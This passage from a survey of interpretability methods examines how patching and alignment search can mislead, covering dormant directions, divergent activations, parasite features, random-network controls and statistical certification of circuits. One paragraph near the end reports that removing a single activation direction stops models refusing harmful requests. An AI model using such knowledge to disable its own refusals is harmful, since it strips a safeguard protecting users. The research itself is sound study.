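The output alone may not reveal that an intervention has created an effect the model does not use. Makelov and colleagues built a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units, with $h = (x, 0, x)$ and $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output, because $h_1$ does not affect $y$ and $h_2$ is always 0. If a researcher copies the value of $h_3$ from a run on 5 into a run on 1, the output becomes 5. If the researcher instead patches along the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

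They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers in later layers use this signal. An MLP layer of 3,072 neurons sits between them, and Wang and colleagues had found that it plays no significant part in the task. Its output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected from the output.

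Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction for the signal in this MLP layer and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one, on sentences with new names and templates. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the repeated name on average.

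| What they patched | In the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction DAS found | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

(Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there they removed the part that the three name movers can't read.)

All three patches work in the residual stream. Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect depended on the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions to exist in any MLP layer between two communicating components.

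Dormant directions could also explain an earlier finding that a small change to one layer's weights can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. In GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues found that these edits closely resemble interventions on a single direction, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant direction.

### The dispute over null spaces

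In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". The null space of a calculation is the set of directions that have no effect on it. Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, argue that a faithful direction can lie partly in the null space, so relying on the null space does not by itself show that an explanation is unfaithful. Activations vary across inputs in whatever directions the earlier layers write to, and these directions can lie partly in the null space of later layers.

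They illustrate this with the three-unit network. They take the direction of $h_3$, which everyone regards as faithful, remove its null-space part, and patch along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The output on 1 rises only to 1.8 instead of 5, so a faithful direction seems to fail the check that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2.

That calculation doesn't quite work, because patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1 and the remainder is shorter than that. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the discrepancy larger. The illusory direction has the same remainder after rescaling, so it also gives 5. The check therefore can't tell the two directions apart in this network, which supports their general point better than their figures do.

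Makelov and colleagues had already conceded something similar. Rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can make the illusory direction take over the role of $h_3$, so the direction counts as illusory only if the original units are the network's real parts. In a language model, the corresponding rotation would mix the MLP layer's neurons with activations elsewhere. They think this would give a worse explanation, because attention heads and MLP layers tend to do different jobs.

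Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual stream direction. The logit difference can fall a long way without changing the answer. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference roughly halves. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such an effect matters even if the answer stays the same, because several components often share a signal, and three with effects of this size would together reliably change the answer. In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

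The two teams agree on the main measurements, which Wu and colleagues approximately reproduced, but still disagree about whether the MLP layer takes part in the task. The layer might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and cancel each other out, in which case patching one of them reveals a real signal. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, partly because near-perfect cancellation would have to be common. The experiment with random weights seems to be the best evidence for their view, since a layer with random weights has learned nothing about names.

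### Activations the network never produces

In the two-number example, the patch produced the activation (0, 1), which no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such activations *divergent* and show that ordinary methods often create them. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Repeated swaps will eventually produce activations outside a region of almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In experiments on language models, DAS, sparse autoencoders and patching with average differences all moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

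Divergence from natural activations is harmless to a claim if it does not change the calculation the claim describes. For example, the next layer may be unaffected by movement in that direction, or it may use only the sign of a number, so that 3 and 30 have the same effect. Divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after the intervention.

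Grant and colleagues give an example with three units that read a four-number activation:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the average A activation and the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

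| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The intervention works, but only through $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural activation. The intervention therefore shows nothing about how the network normally recognises an A.

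A divergent activation can also seem harmless until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a number from the context that can change the answer to a third class, C. Without the intervention, no value below 1 can produce C, but after it, any value above 0.75 does. A researcher who tested only contexts with values below 0.75 would see the expected answer A every time.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a training term that keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this term reduced divergence without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), as long as it wasn't weighted too heavily. In a small artificial task, alignments with less divergence also did better on classes left out of their training. Still, even a small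 divergence can activate a hidden pathway, while some large ones are harmless. Grant and colleagues acknowledge having no general way to tell which divergences are harmful, partly because this depends on the researcher's claim.

### Interventions that training supports

Another way to avoid unnatural activations is to use only interventions that the model learned to handle in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable because nobody trained those models to make the explanations valid. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked words, so a mask is an ordinary input for it. A researcher can therefore test whether a word in the prompt matters by replacing it with a mask.

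Steerling-8B also has a layer just before the output that represents human-readable concepts from a library of more than 33,000. Each logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder for whatever the concepts leave out, so a researcher can calculate exactly what each concept contributes and can strengthen or suppress it. On benchmarks, the model scored within about 10 per cent of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

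This approach addresses the cause of the problem, but only for a few kinds of intervention. Training prepares the model for masked words and gives its concepts a definite role at the end of the network. It does not specify how the earlier layers compute which concepts apply, so a researcher who patches those layers faces the same difficulties as in any other model. The approach also does not help with models already trained in the usual way.

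### Parasite features

An intervention can mislead even without a null space or a dormant direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Someone adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A researcher can now patch along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying the value along this halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man will turn "is" into "are", as if the model treated feminine subjects as plural.

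Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Real models don't need an added neuron for this, because they already represent many input properties that a given task doesn't require.

The team proved that an invertible linear map can make a false variable of this kind pass every swap if three conditions hold:

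- Some direction clearly separates the two kinds of input, such as masculine and feminine subjects.
- Some direction steers the output. Activations far enough along it give one output, and activations far enough the other way give the other.
- The two directions aren't parallel, and inputs of the same kind lie close together along the separating direction, compared with how far activations are from the point where the output changes.

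The proof rests on a simple property of linear maps. Swapping one coordinate of such a map changes the activation to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h(b) + \langle r,\; h(s) - h(b)\rangle\, w,$$

where $r$ is the direction that the swap reads from and $w$ is the direction that it writes to. A general linear map allows $r$ and $w$ to differ, so the swap can read gender and write number. It can also amplify the difference as much as necessary.

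For example, suppose the gender value is within 0.1 of −1 for masculine subjects and within 0.1 of 1 for feminine ones. The number value is −2 for every singular subject, and the model uses a singular verb below −1 and a plural verb above 1. A swap adds twice the difference in gender value to the number value. When the source is feminine and the original subject is masculine and singular, the number value rises by at least 3.6, to at least 1.6, and the verb becomes plural. When both subjects have the same gender, their gender values differ by at most 0.2, so the swap changes the number value by at most 0.4 and the verb stays singular.

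Rotations are safer because they read and write along the same direction and can't amplify anything. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, but under stricter conditions. In this example, the gender values would have to be above 3 or below -3.

They then tried to make subject gender control verb number in Pythia-1b. The training sentences all had singular subjects, and the target verb was "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". Their map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates, which makes it barely more flexible than the rotations of ordinary DAS. With this map, gender strongly controlled the verb on held-out sentences. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. The more flexible map also did better in Qwen2-1.5B, but the two were about equal in GPT2-medium, possibly because rotations can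 find parasite features there too.

### The carry in Llama

A parasite feature that links a subject's gender to the choice between "is" and "are" is unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would propose that a model uses gender for this. A carry is a plausible step in addition, but rotations had found at best faint signs of one in Llama-3.1-8B. With the more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found an apparent carry variable at layer 20. Copying the carry from one sum into another produced the expected answer at least 96.6 per cent of the time. For example, copying the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should give 81 instead of 91.

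The same method also works for absurd algorithms. A real carry should change the answer by 10. The researchers trained new maps in which the presence or absence of a carry changed the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, and each of these also succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time. The model's activations evidently differ between sums that carry and sums that don't, and contain directions that change the answer by various amounts. A map can link the carry difference to any of these directions, so its success with 10 is little evidence that the model itself links them that way.

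The researchers also ablated the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 per cent to 98.8 per cent. With random subspaces of the same size ablated instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent, with a spread of 0.13. The drop may be slightly more than chance, but it is tiny for a variable that is supposed to help decide the tens digit. Sutter and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model never uses the subspace, because later components can compensate for an ablation.

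The researchers also used a geometric diagnostic. They moved the activation of a randomly chosen prompt to each point of a grid on the plane formed by the map's two coordinates, and recorded how the output changed. For the supposed carry, sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal, both in a region where the intervention did not change the answer. The answer rose or fell by 10 only at points further out along the other diagonal, where there were no ordinary sums. The plane for gender and verb number had the same layout.

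For comparison, they trained the same type of map on a feature that Pythia does use, whether the subject is singular or plural. Activations from singular prompts lay in the region that gives singular verbs, and activations from plural prompts lay in the region that gives plural verbs, so moving an activation from one group to the other also moved it towards the other output. With a parasite feature, moving between the groups leaves the output unchanged, so to change the output the map has to convert the difference between the groups into movement in another direction.

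The diagnosis is less certain for the carry than for gender. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as one that joins causally independent directions, but they admit independence is hard to define in a network. Gender and verb number are unrelated in English grammar, which settles the question of independence for that task. Carrying is related to the tens digit, so the diagnosis there depends on the absurd algorithms, the ablation and the geometry. Together these are strong evidence against this particular variable, but Llama may still represent the carry in some non-linear form that the map couldn't find.

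### Checks that catch these effects and checks that miss them

Testing on new data doesn't solve the problem, because the illusory direction in GPT-2 and the parasite features all worked on held-out examples. Removing the null-space part of the MLP direction in GPT-2 showed that the direction was illusory. But this test would miss a parasite feature whose separating direction the model uses for something else, as Pythia presumably uses gender to choose between "he" and "she". It is more informative to train the same map to produce an effect that the variable shouldn't have, as with the absurd carries. Like the scrambled-label control for a planted cue, this shows how much of the success comes from the fitting procedure.

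Researchers can also compare the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out that published results often show a larger effect for part of an activation than for the whole. In one example, patching a single direction found by DAS in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's verdict on a film review about three times as far as replacing the entire input did. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-number example, patching along one diagonal raises $h_2$ by 1 and patching along the other lowers it by 1, so the two effects sum to zero, which is the effect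 of copying both numbers.

Much of the excess comes from DAS's usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a bigger push towards the predicted answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Their comparison can also be made without training, and it would probably reveal the excess effect of the gender feature, since copying the whole activation from one singular subject to another should leave the verb singular. It is less useful for the carry, where the predicted answer, 81, belongs to neither sum. Copying the whole activation shouldn't produce 81 even if the carry variable is real. Researchers also have to measure the size of the effect, because IIA records only whether the answer changed and can miss an excess.

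Measuring how unnatural a patched activation looks is a surprisingly poor way to detect whether an intervention worked through a pathway the model does not otherwise use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could influence the output when an intervention pushed later activations outside their normal range. Switching the pathways off showed which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. Liu and Chen then tested which checks could identify, among the interventions that had produced the expected answer, those that had done so through a planted pathway.

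On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at detecting interventions that worked for the wrong reason, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. Those interventions tended to look more natural at the point of intervention. Liu and Chen's method instead reruns the intervention while holding each downstream neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same output, and measures how much of the effect disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range.

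It did much worse when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations against similar natural activations scored 0.73 to 0.85 in some of these cases but was close to chance in others.

DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. Liu and Chen had designed the pathways to have large effects, so the result shows that DAS will use a hidden pathway if one is available, but it doesn't show that ordinary models contain many.

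In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. On subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did when the researchers used a version of DAS barred from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures leave out pathways that stay within the normal range, and could also leave out parasite features, which can steer the output along a direction the model uses all the time.

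## How many tests a claim about a mechanism needs

Every score in a causal or behavioural test is an average over a sample. A researcher picks some inputs and some interventions, runs the network on them, and reports how often the explanation was right. The score depends on the sample, and changing the kind of intervention changes what the score measures. For example, if a researcher tested one-alone on a not-both network and happened to try only swaps on which the two algorithms agree, the reported interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) would be 100 per cent instead of 62.5.

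### Random networks as a control

One way to test whether a score is meaningful is to apply the same method to a network that can't contain the mechanism. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, which should change any map that depends on what the classifier learned. Maps from plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training.

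The result depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on artificial images with several objects, only one of which determined the right label, and this time Guided Backpropagation passed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this kind of control to interpretability in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network as well and calculating

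$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 copies do as well as the trained network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough for $p$ to fall below the usual limit of 0.05, since its smallest possible value is then 1/21.

This control changed the results of three probing experiments. In the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. Probes that predicted the location of a place from its name reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45 in Pythia-160m before the first layer, because the model's initial representations of words already contain geographical information. Later layers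 added to this, and by the final layer probes on the trained model clearly outperformed those on copies with random layers.

The same control would expose the perfect alignments that Sutter and colleagues found in untrained networks. But beating random networks is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. Passing it shows that the result depends on training, and two incompatible explanations of the same trained network can both pass.

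### Random circuits as a control

Researchers can also compare a circuit with random circuits from the same model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested whether known circuits match the full model better than at least 90 per cent of random circuits do. The indirect object identification circuit passed even when the random circuits were 90 per cent of the size of the full model, so its score is not due to chance.

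They also devised three stricter tests:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- *Independence.* After the researcher removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- *Minimality.* Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researcher has added.

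| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing the documentation of Python functions | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year ("from the year 1973 to the year 19") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could delete about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect object circuit and about half of those in the circuit that handles years without making either circuit much less faithful.

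The failures in this table are more informative than the passes. In all three tests, a circuit passes unless the data reveal a defect, and a small sample reveals fewer defects. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss defects. To count a pass as evidence for the circuit, a researcher needs a test that the circuit fails unless enough data support it.

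### How much a discovered circuit varies

The circuit itself is also an estimate, because researchers find it using a sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much it varies, beginning with the effect of patching a single connection in GPT-2 small. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of this effect was often about half its average. Researchers usually approximate the effect with gradients to save computation, and the standard deviation of the approximation was often larger than its average.

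They then drew 100 new datasets by sampling from the original prompts with replacement, found a circuit from each, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 20 connections each, 15 of them shared, have an index of 15/25, or 0.6. These are the averages over three language models and up to three tasks:

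| How the prompts varied | Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to wording, even though particular connections vary. However, they didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, so the resampling and paraphrasing results average over different tasks.

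The settings of the discovery method made an even larger difference. For the task about years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet both disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts, so comparing their scores would not have shown which to prefer.

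Many of the circuits in this study reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. In the same model, those for indirect object identification disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Circuits that reproduce the behaviour well might vary less. Méloux and colleagues also point out that instability is consistent with the existence of many equally good circuits but doesn't prove it, since some of the variation may be noise that more data would remove. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

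Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, make the circuit stable by construction. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, find a circuit from what is left, and repeat this many times. A component goes into the final circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the results, and stays out if it is missing from more than that share. Otherwise the method makes no decision about it. With high confidence, the decisions it does make will then survive any

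$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of examples. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, $r$ is 4. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. The guarantee concerns stability alone, though, and a method that always returned the same wrong circuit would earn it too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a different guarantee, using software that verifies neural networks to prove that a circuit's properties hold for every input in a continuous region.

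### Confidence sequences

For a fixed circuit and a fixed test, the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, begins by defining what the researcher is trying to estimate:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[Y(X, I)].$$

Here $X$ is an input drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. IIA has this form, with $Y$ equal to 1 when the network and the algorithm agree.

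The choice of $\Pi$ can determine the result. Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits, then tested the result by swapping each remaining unit's activation with probability $p$. One simplified version agreed with the original network 98.4 per cent of the time when $p$ was 0.1, but only 55.9 per cent of the time when $p$ was 0.5.

A standard interval for $\theta$ after $n$ trials is the observed average plus or minus

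$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error and the logarithm is natural. With $\delta = 0.05$, 1,000 trials give a margin of about 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of 1 point takes more than 18,000. This interval is valid only if the researcher chooses $n$ in advance. Someone who checks the score every hundred trials and stops when it looks good has many chances to be lucky.

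A *confidence sequence* removes this restriction. It gives an interval after every trial, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$ all of these intervals contain $\theta$ at once, so the researcher can stop at any time. Asiaee builds the tightest ones from imaginary bets. To test whether the true average could be $m$, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it after each trial by

$$1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - m),$$

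where the gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the result. If the average really is $m$, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any $m$ against which the gambler has reached 20. For example, suppose that $m$ is 0.9, the stake is 0.5 and every trial succeeds. The money grows by 5 per cent per trial and passes 20 on the 62nd.

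Asiaee applied this to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The test copies the circuit's activations from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one, and the score is the share of the lost logit difference that this restores.

| Circuit | Average recovery | Trials to certify at least 0.90 | Trials to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
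| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With a simpler confidence sequence that doesn't account for how much the scores vary, the 13-head circuit took 1,875 trials to reach the lower threshold and had not reached the higher one after 2,000.

The 3-head circuit does almost as well as the 13-head one, so a high certified recovery does not show that the smaller circuit is complete. The score also caps recovery at 100 per cent, which hides circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the model does.

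### Information distance and the number of trials

In these results, the number of trials needed rises steeply as the true score approaches the threshold. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general law that explains this and also covers claims that no amount of data can establish.

Here $\theta$ is the network's mechanism, meaning the rule by which each state of the network produces the next. (This is a different $\theta$ from Asiaee's average.) A claim has the form $F(\theta) > c$, where $F$ is a number that depends on the mechanism. A *certificate* of level $\alpha$ is a rule for when to stop testing and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it under this rule is at most $\alpha$.

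An experiment consists of actions, such as patching a particular head on a random prompt. Let $P^a_\theta$ be the probabilities of the possible outcomes of action $a$ under the mechanism $\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how quickly an action distinguishes the true mechanism from another one, $\theta'$:

$$\text{KL}(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}) = \sum_y P^a_\theta(y) \log \frac{P^a_\theta(y)}{P^a_{\theta'}(y)}.$$

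This is the average evidence per trial, on a logarithmic scale, in favour of $\theta$ over $\theta'$. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all mechanisms that would make the claim false, the *information distance* is

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \, \inf_{\theta' \in \mathcal{H}} \, \sum_a w_a \, \text{KL}(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}).$$

The researcher divides the trials among the actions in proportions $w_a$. The formula finds the false alternative that is hardest to rule out under each division, then picks the division that does best against its hardest alternative.

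He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average,

$$\text{at least } \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*} \text{ trials}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, this is 2.996 / 0.01, or about 300 trials. The bound also limits the probability of certifying the claim within $B$ trials to at most $(BD^* + \log 2)/\log(1/\alpha)$, so a researcher who can run only 100 trials will succeed at most 57 per cent of the time.

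A distance of 0.01 is quite ordinary. Suppose the claim is that swapping a particular set of heads changes the answer as predicted more than 90 per cent of the time. Each trial either succeeds or fails, and the nearest false alternative is a success rate of exactly 90 per cent:

| True success rate | $D^*$ | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.0102 | 293 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | 1,265 |
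| 91% | 0.0006 | 5,230 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tests needed. Researchers can get close to the minimum without knowing the mechanism in advance by adjusting the experiment as results come in. In simulated tests of about 1,200 claims about language-model circuits, the median number of tests was 2.3 times the minimum.

### When behaviour provides no evidence

If $D^*$ is zero, a true claim passes a certificate with probability at most $\alpha$, the same limit that applies to a false claim, however many trials the researcher runs. He et al. give an example of this for behavioural tests.

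One of their systems is a recurrent network, meaning information can travel in loops. Each of its four units computes whether an odd number of the other three are 1, and is correct 78 to 85 per cent of the time. The input is the value of unit 1, and the output is its value two steps later. The input reaches the output through all three other units, whose own starting values each arrive twice and cancel out. Because the units make errors, the output equals the input only 57.8 per cent of the time.

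The other system is a chain in which unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2, each correctly 69.7 per cent of the time. The output of unit 3 equals the input when both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.697² + 0.303², or 57.8 per cent.

Experiments that only set the input and read the output two steps later cannot distinguish the recurrent network from the chain. The two systems differ in integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness that reflects how much causal influence a system loses when it is cut into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. For the claim that this measure is above zero, these behavioural trials have a $D^*$ of zero, so repeating them adds no evidence. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives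 the same odds in about four trials.

He and colleagues prove that for every recurrent network and any chosen delay, there is a chain-like network that produces the same outputs at that delay. Outputs at a different delay may still distinguish the two. The result therefore shows that a given behavioural test can miss some differences in mechanism, however often it is repeated, but not that all behavioural evidence is worthless.

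### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

The same problem arises in trained networks. He and colleagues define the size of a circuit as the smallest number of components whose activations, when copied from another input, make the network give that input's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. They trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. All 30 always answered correctly, but ten had circuits of two units, nineteen of three, and one of four.

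Ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed also ended up with different circuits. On indirect object identification, all ten were 91 to 99 per cent accurate. Two needed only one attention head, four needed exactly two and three needed exactly three. In the last, no pair was enough, and the smallest circuit the search found had five. (These circuits are much smaller than Wang and colleagues' 26 heads because the swap happens only at the final word, so it doesn't test the earlier steps.)

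Circuits also changed within a single run. From step 20,000 to the end of training, one model's accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent, but the success rate of its best single head fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent, and the size of its smallest known circuit changed twelve times. An explanation of one model may therefore not hold for a retrained copy or a later checkpoint, even one that performs equally well.

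Circuit size can change abruptly. If the success rate of the best pair of heads rises from 89.9 to 90.1 per cent, the circuit size drops from three heads to two. The claim "at most two heads suffice" is then true, but certifying it would take more than 500,000 trials on average, because a tiny change in the network would make it false.

### Claims based on 100 prompts

Researchers commonly run every candidate circuit on the same batch of prompts and accept a claim if any candidate's score exceeds the threshold. He and colleagues tested this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted them 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000. Chance alone can produce errors this often, since a circuit whose true success rate is 89.5 per cent will succeed on 91 or more of 100 prompts nearly four times in ten. The certificates accepted none of these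 false claims in 3,600 attempts.

They then tested claims about seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, in four stages:

1. Search for small sets of attention heads that carry the answer to a task.
2. Estimate their success rates in a pilot study.
3. Register each claim, such as "at most three heads suffice", together with its predicted cost.
4. Test the claim on new prompts until the certificate asserts it or the budget runs out.

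The researchers certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. This success rate is little guide to interpretability claims in general, because they registered only claims that the pilot study had already supported. They could, however, predict how many interventions a test would need before running it. The number fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the claims, although the range was meant to cover only 80 per cent.

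The number of tests a claim needs depends heavily on its wording. In the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it took 100 interventions to certify that some set of three heads is enough for recalling capital cities, because finding one such set proves the claim. It took 800 to certify that no single head is enough, and 114,148 to certify that no pair is, because the test had to rule out every pair. Certifying that a circuit is the smallest possible one can therefore take a thousand times as many interventions as certifying that it works.

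He and colleagues also tested the claim about safety training that removing a single direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. In five models, 120 to 200 trials were enough. The models refused 65 to 91 per cent of 572 harmful requests with the direction intact and at most 1.4 per cent without it.

### The claim, the threshold and the inputs

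A certificate applies only to the threshold and the inputs in the claim. In the smallest of the seven models, two heads are enough for indirect object identification if the swap has to work half the time, and three if it has to work 90 per cent of the time. The GPT-2 prompts came from 12 sentence templates, so a certificate for them doesn't cover other sentences, and a circuit found on one kind of sentence can do much worse on another.

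A certificate also doesn't show that the claim was the right one to test. Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimation and identification. More trials make the estimate of a score more precise, but they can't show that the score measures what the researcher cares about. Sutter and colleagues' absurd carry variables, which change a sum by anything from 1 to 9 instead of 10, worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. By the formula above, about 95 trials might be enough to certify, correctly, that one of them works more than 90 per cent of the time, even though the model doesn't add that way.

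## Whether several kinds of evidence should be required together

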